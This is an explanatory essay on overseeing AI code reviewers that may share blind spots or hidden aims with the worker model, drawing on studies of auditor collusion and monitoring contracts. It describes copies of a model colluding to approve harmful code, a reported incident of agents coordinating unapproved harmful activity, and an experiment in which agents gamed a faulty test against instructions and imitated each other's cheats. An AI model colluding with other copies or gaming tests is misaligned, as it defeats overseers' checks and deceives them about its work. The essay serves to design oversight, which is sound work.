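In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found only 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particulates, when 59 percent were above it. The auditors therefore missed at least 88 percent of the plants that broke the rule.

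The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. That is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because poor instruments would have produced errors in both directions.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed the arrangement for some of the plants. Those plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid from a common fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings, and auditors later earned more for accuracy. The auditors then filed far fewer false reports of compliance, and the plants cut their pollution.

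This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what plants emitted. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, since they were made together. But the audits improved without anyone looking for more honest auditors, which suggests that much of the problem was who hired and paid them.

The same reform would be harder to apply to two copies of a model. A plant and its auditor had different interests, so one had to pay the other, and somebody else could change the terms of payment. If two copies have the same hidden aim, the reviewer approves harmful code without a bribe because doing so serves that aim, and the company has no payment to change. Random assignment doesn't help either if every available reviewer is another copy.

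Most errors that copies share can be explained without a hidden aim. But Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of the agents refused.

### Who monitors the monitor

A supervisor can also fail by not bothering to check. If workers nearly always do good work, she can report "all fine" without looking and nearly always be right. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes her responsible for looking, even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see what she observed. The principal occasionally and secretly tells the worker to do a job badly, and the supervisor's pay depends on whether she reports it.

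Suppose a check costs the supervisor $4 in effort and the principal arranges for 1 job in 20 to be bad. A bonus of $100 for each arranged failure she reports is worth $5 per check on average, so checking is worth her effort. She must also lose money for false alarms, or she could collect every bonus by calling every job bad. The principal gives up a little good work in return for the checking. Rahman calls this "virtual enforcement" because workers do the job properly almost all the time, but not always.

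The contract works only if the supervisor can't tell an arranged failure from a real one. If the worker told her which failures were arranged, she could report those, collect her bonuses and ignore the rest. The bonuses also have to motivate her, and the company may have nothing to offer that would motivate a model reviewer. Arranged failures would still let the company test the model, because it knows how many there were and can count how many the model found.

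Another answer is to appoint someone to check the supervisor, and someone else to check that person. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) examines such a chain, assuming that its members have no ethical motives and that neighbors can strike corrupt bargains. It finds that if rewards and punishments have any upper limit, monitoring fails however long the chain is. The result depends on those assumptions, and a single member who cares about the outcome, or who can't bargain with the neighbors, would change it. For the pump maker, this is a reason to spend money on one independent reviewer before adding a fourth copy of the model.

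### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Many agents can also go wrong together without an agreement or a shared goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written only to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

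Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams whose members could read a record of one another's work, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

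The evidence on whether cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. In a separate experiment, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The habit seems to depend heavily on what an agent can see, which should somewhat reassure a manager who starts each task in a new session.

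This looks like imitation. The agents didn't need to make a deal, and the one that cheated first gained nothing when others copied it. Agents cheated about as often when they saw a message from the cheater recommending the cheat (53 of 84) as when they didn't (54 of 84). The "accepted" label mattered much more, and agents often treated it as permission in their written reasoning. They could also see in the record a solution that worked when every honest one had failed.

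The checker wasn't colluding with the workers either. When Vaid used an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, whereas a colluding reviewer would have approved them. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it, nearly always despite a label saying the reviewer had rejected it. The rejected work did harm because it stayed where other agents could read it.

This means the manager can't treat *p* as fixed in her arithmetic. If the reviewer approves one bad script and later agents can read the approval, many of them may write bad scripts too. She can reduce this risk with little effort by keeping rejected work out of the shared record and telling the other agents about a problem early. In one of the experiments, a warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

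### Which remedy to pay for

| Remedy | Shared blind spots | Leniency | Collusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer from a different developer | Helps somewhat, if it is just as capable | Helps more, though some bias toward similar work may remain | Helps if the two models don't have the same aims | A second supplier, which will see the company's code |
| Human rechecks | Help where people can follow the code | Remove the model's bias toward its own work | Help if the models can't predict which scripts people will read | About $4 a script, and the programmer's time |
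| An outside audit | Can uncover them, but only in the work it samples | Can measure it | Helps if the company under audit doesn't choose or pay the auditor | Fees, and access to code and records |

Using a reviewer model from another developer is usually the cheapest way to reduce the chance that the checker and the worker make the same mistakes. The manager should choose the reviewer first for how many faults it finds and then for how much it differs from the worker, since a weak model from another developer may miss more faults than a copy of the worker would. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Using several reviewers may also cost several times as much as using one, and those after the first two or three may add little independent evidence.

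Whether human rechecks are worth their price depends on *s*. In the earlier figures for routine code, 1 script in 1,000 is harmful and costs $10,000. If the model's review has a miss rate of 10 percent apart from any shared cause, the harm that gets past it costs an average of $1 per script when *s* is zero. A programmer who catches 80 percent of that harm saves 80 cents for $4 of work. When *s* is 0.5, the remaining harm costs $5.50 per script, and the programmer saves $4.40. Rereading every script therefore pays only if *s* is above about 0.44. Rereading 1 script in 10 costs 40 cents per script and stops only 8 percent of the remaining harm, but it creates a risk of discovery that the models can't remove by agreeing with each other.

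The manager can't easily estimate *s* by waiting for real failures, because they are too rare. She would do better to have the programmer collect faults the model has made, put 100 of them into new scripts, and count how many the reviewer finds. The programmer could then repeat the test with 100 faults of similar difficulty from human programmers. If the reviewer found far fewer of the model's faults, that would show that the reviewer shares the model's blind spots or is lenient toward its work. The exercise would take the programmer a few days.

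Planting faults in scripts wouldn't reveal collusion, because a reviewer that recognized them could report them all and still approve scripts with real faults. To detect collusion, she needs someone who reads a random sample of real scripts and gains nothing by approving them. Her own programmer can do this for routine code, unless she judges him by how quickly scripts go live, which would give him a reason to find nothing wrong.
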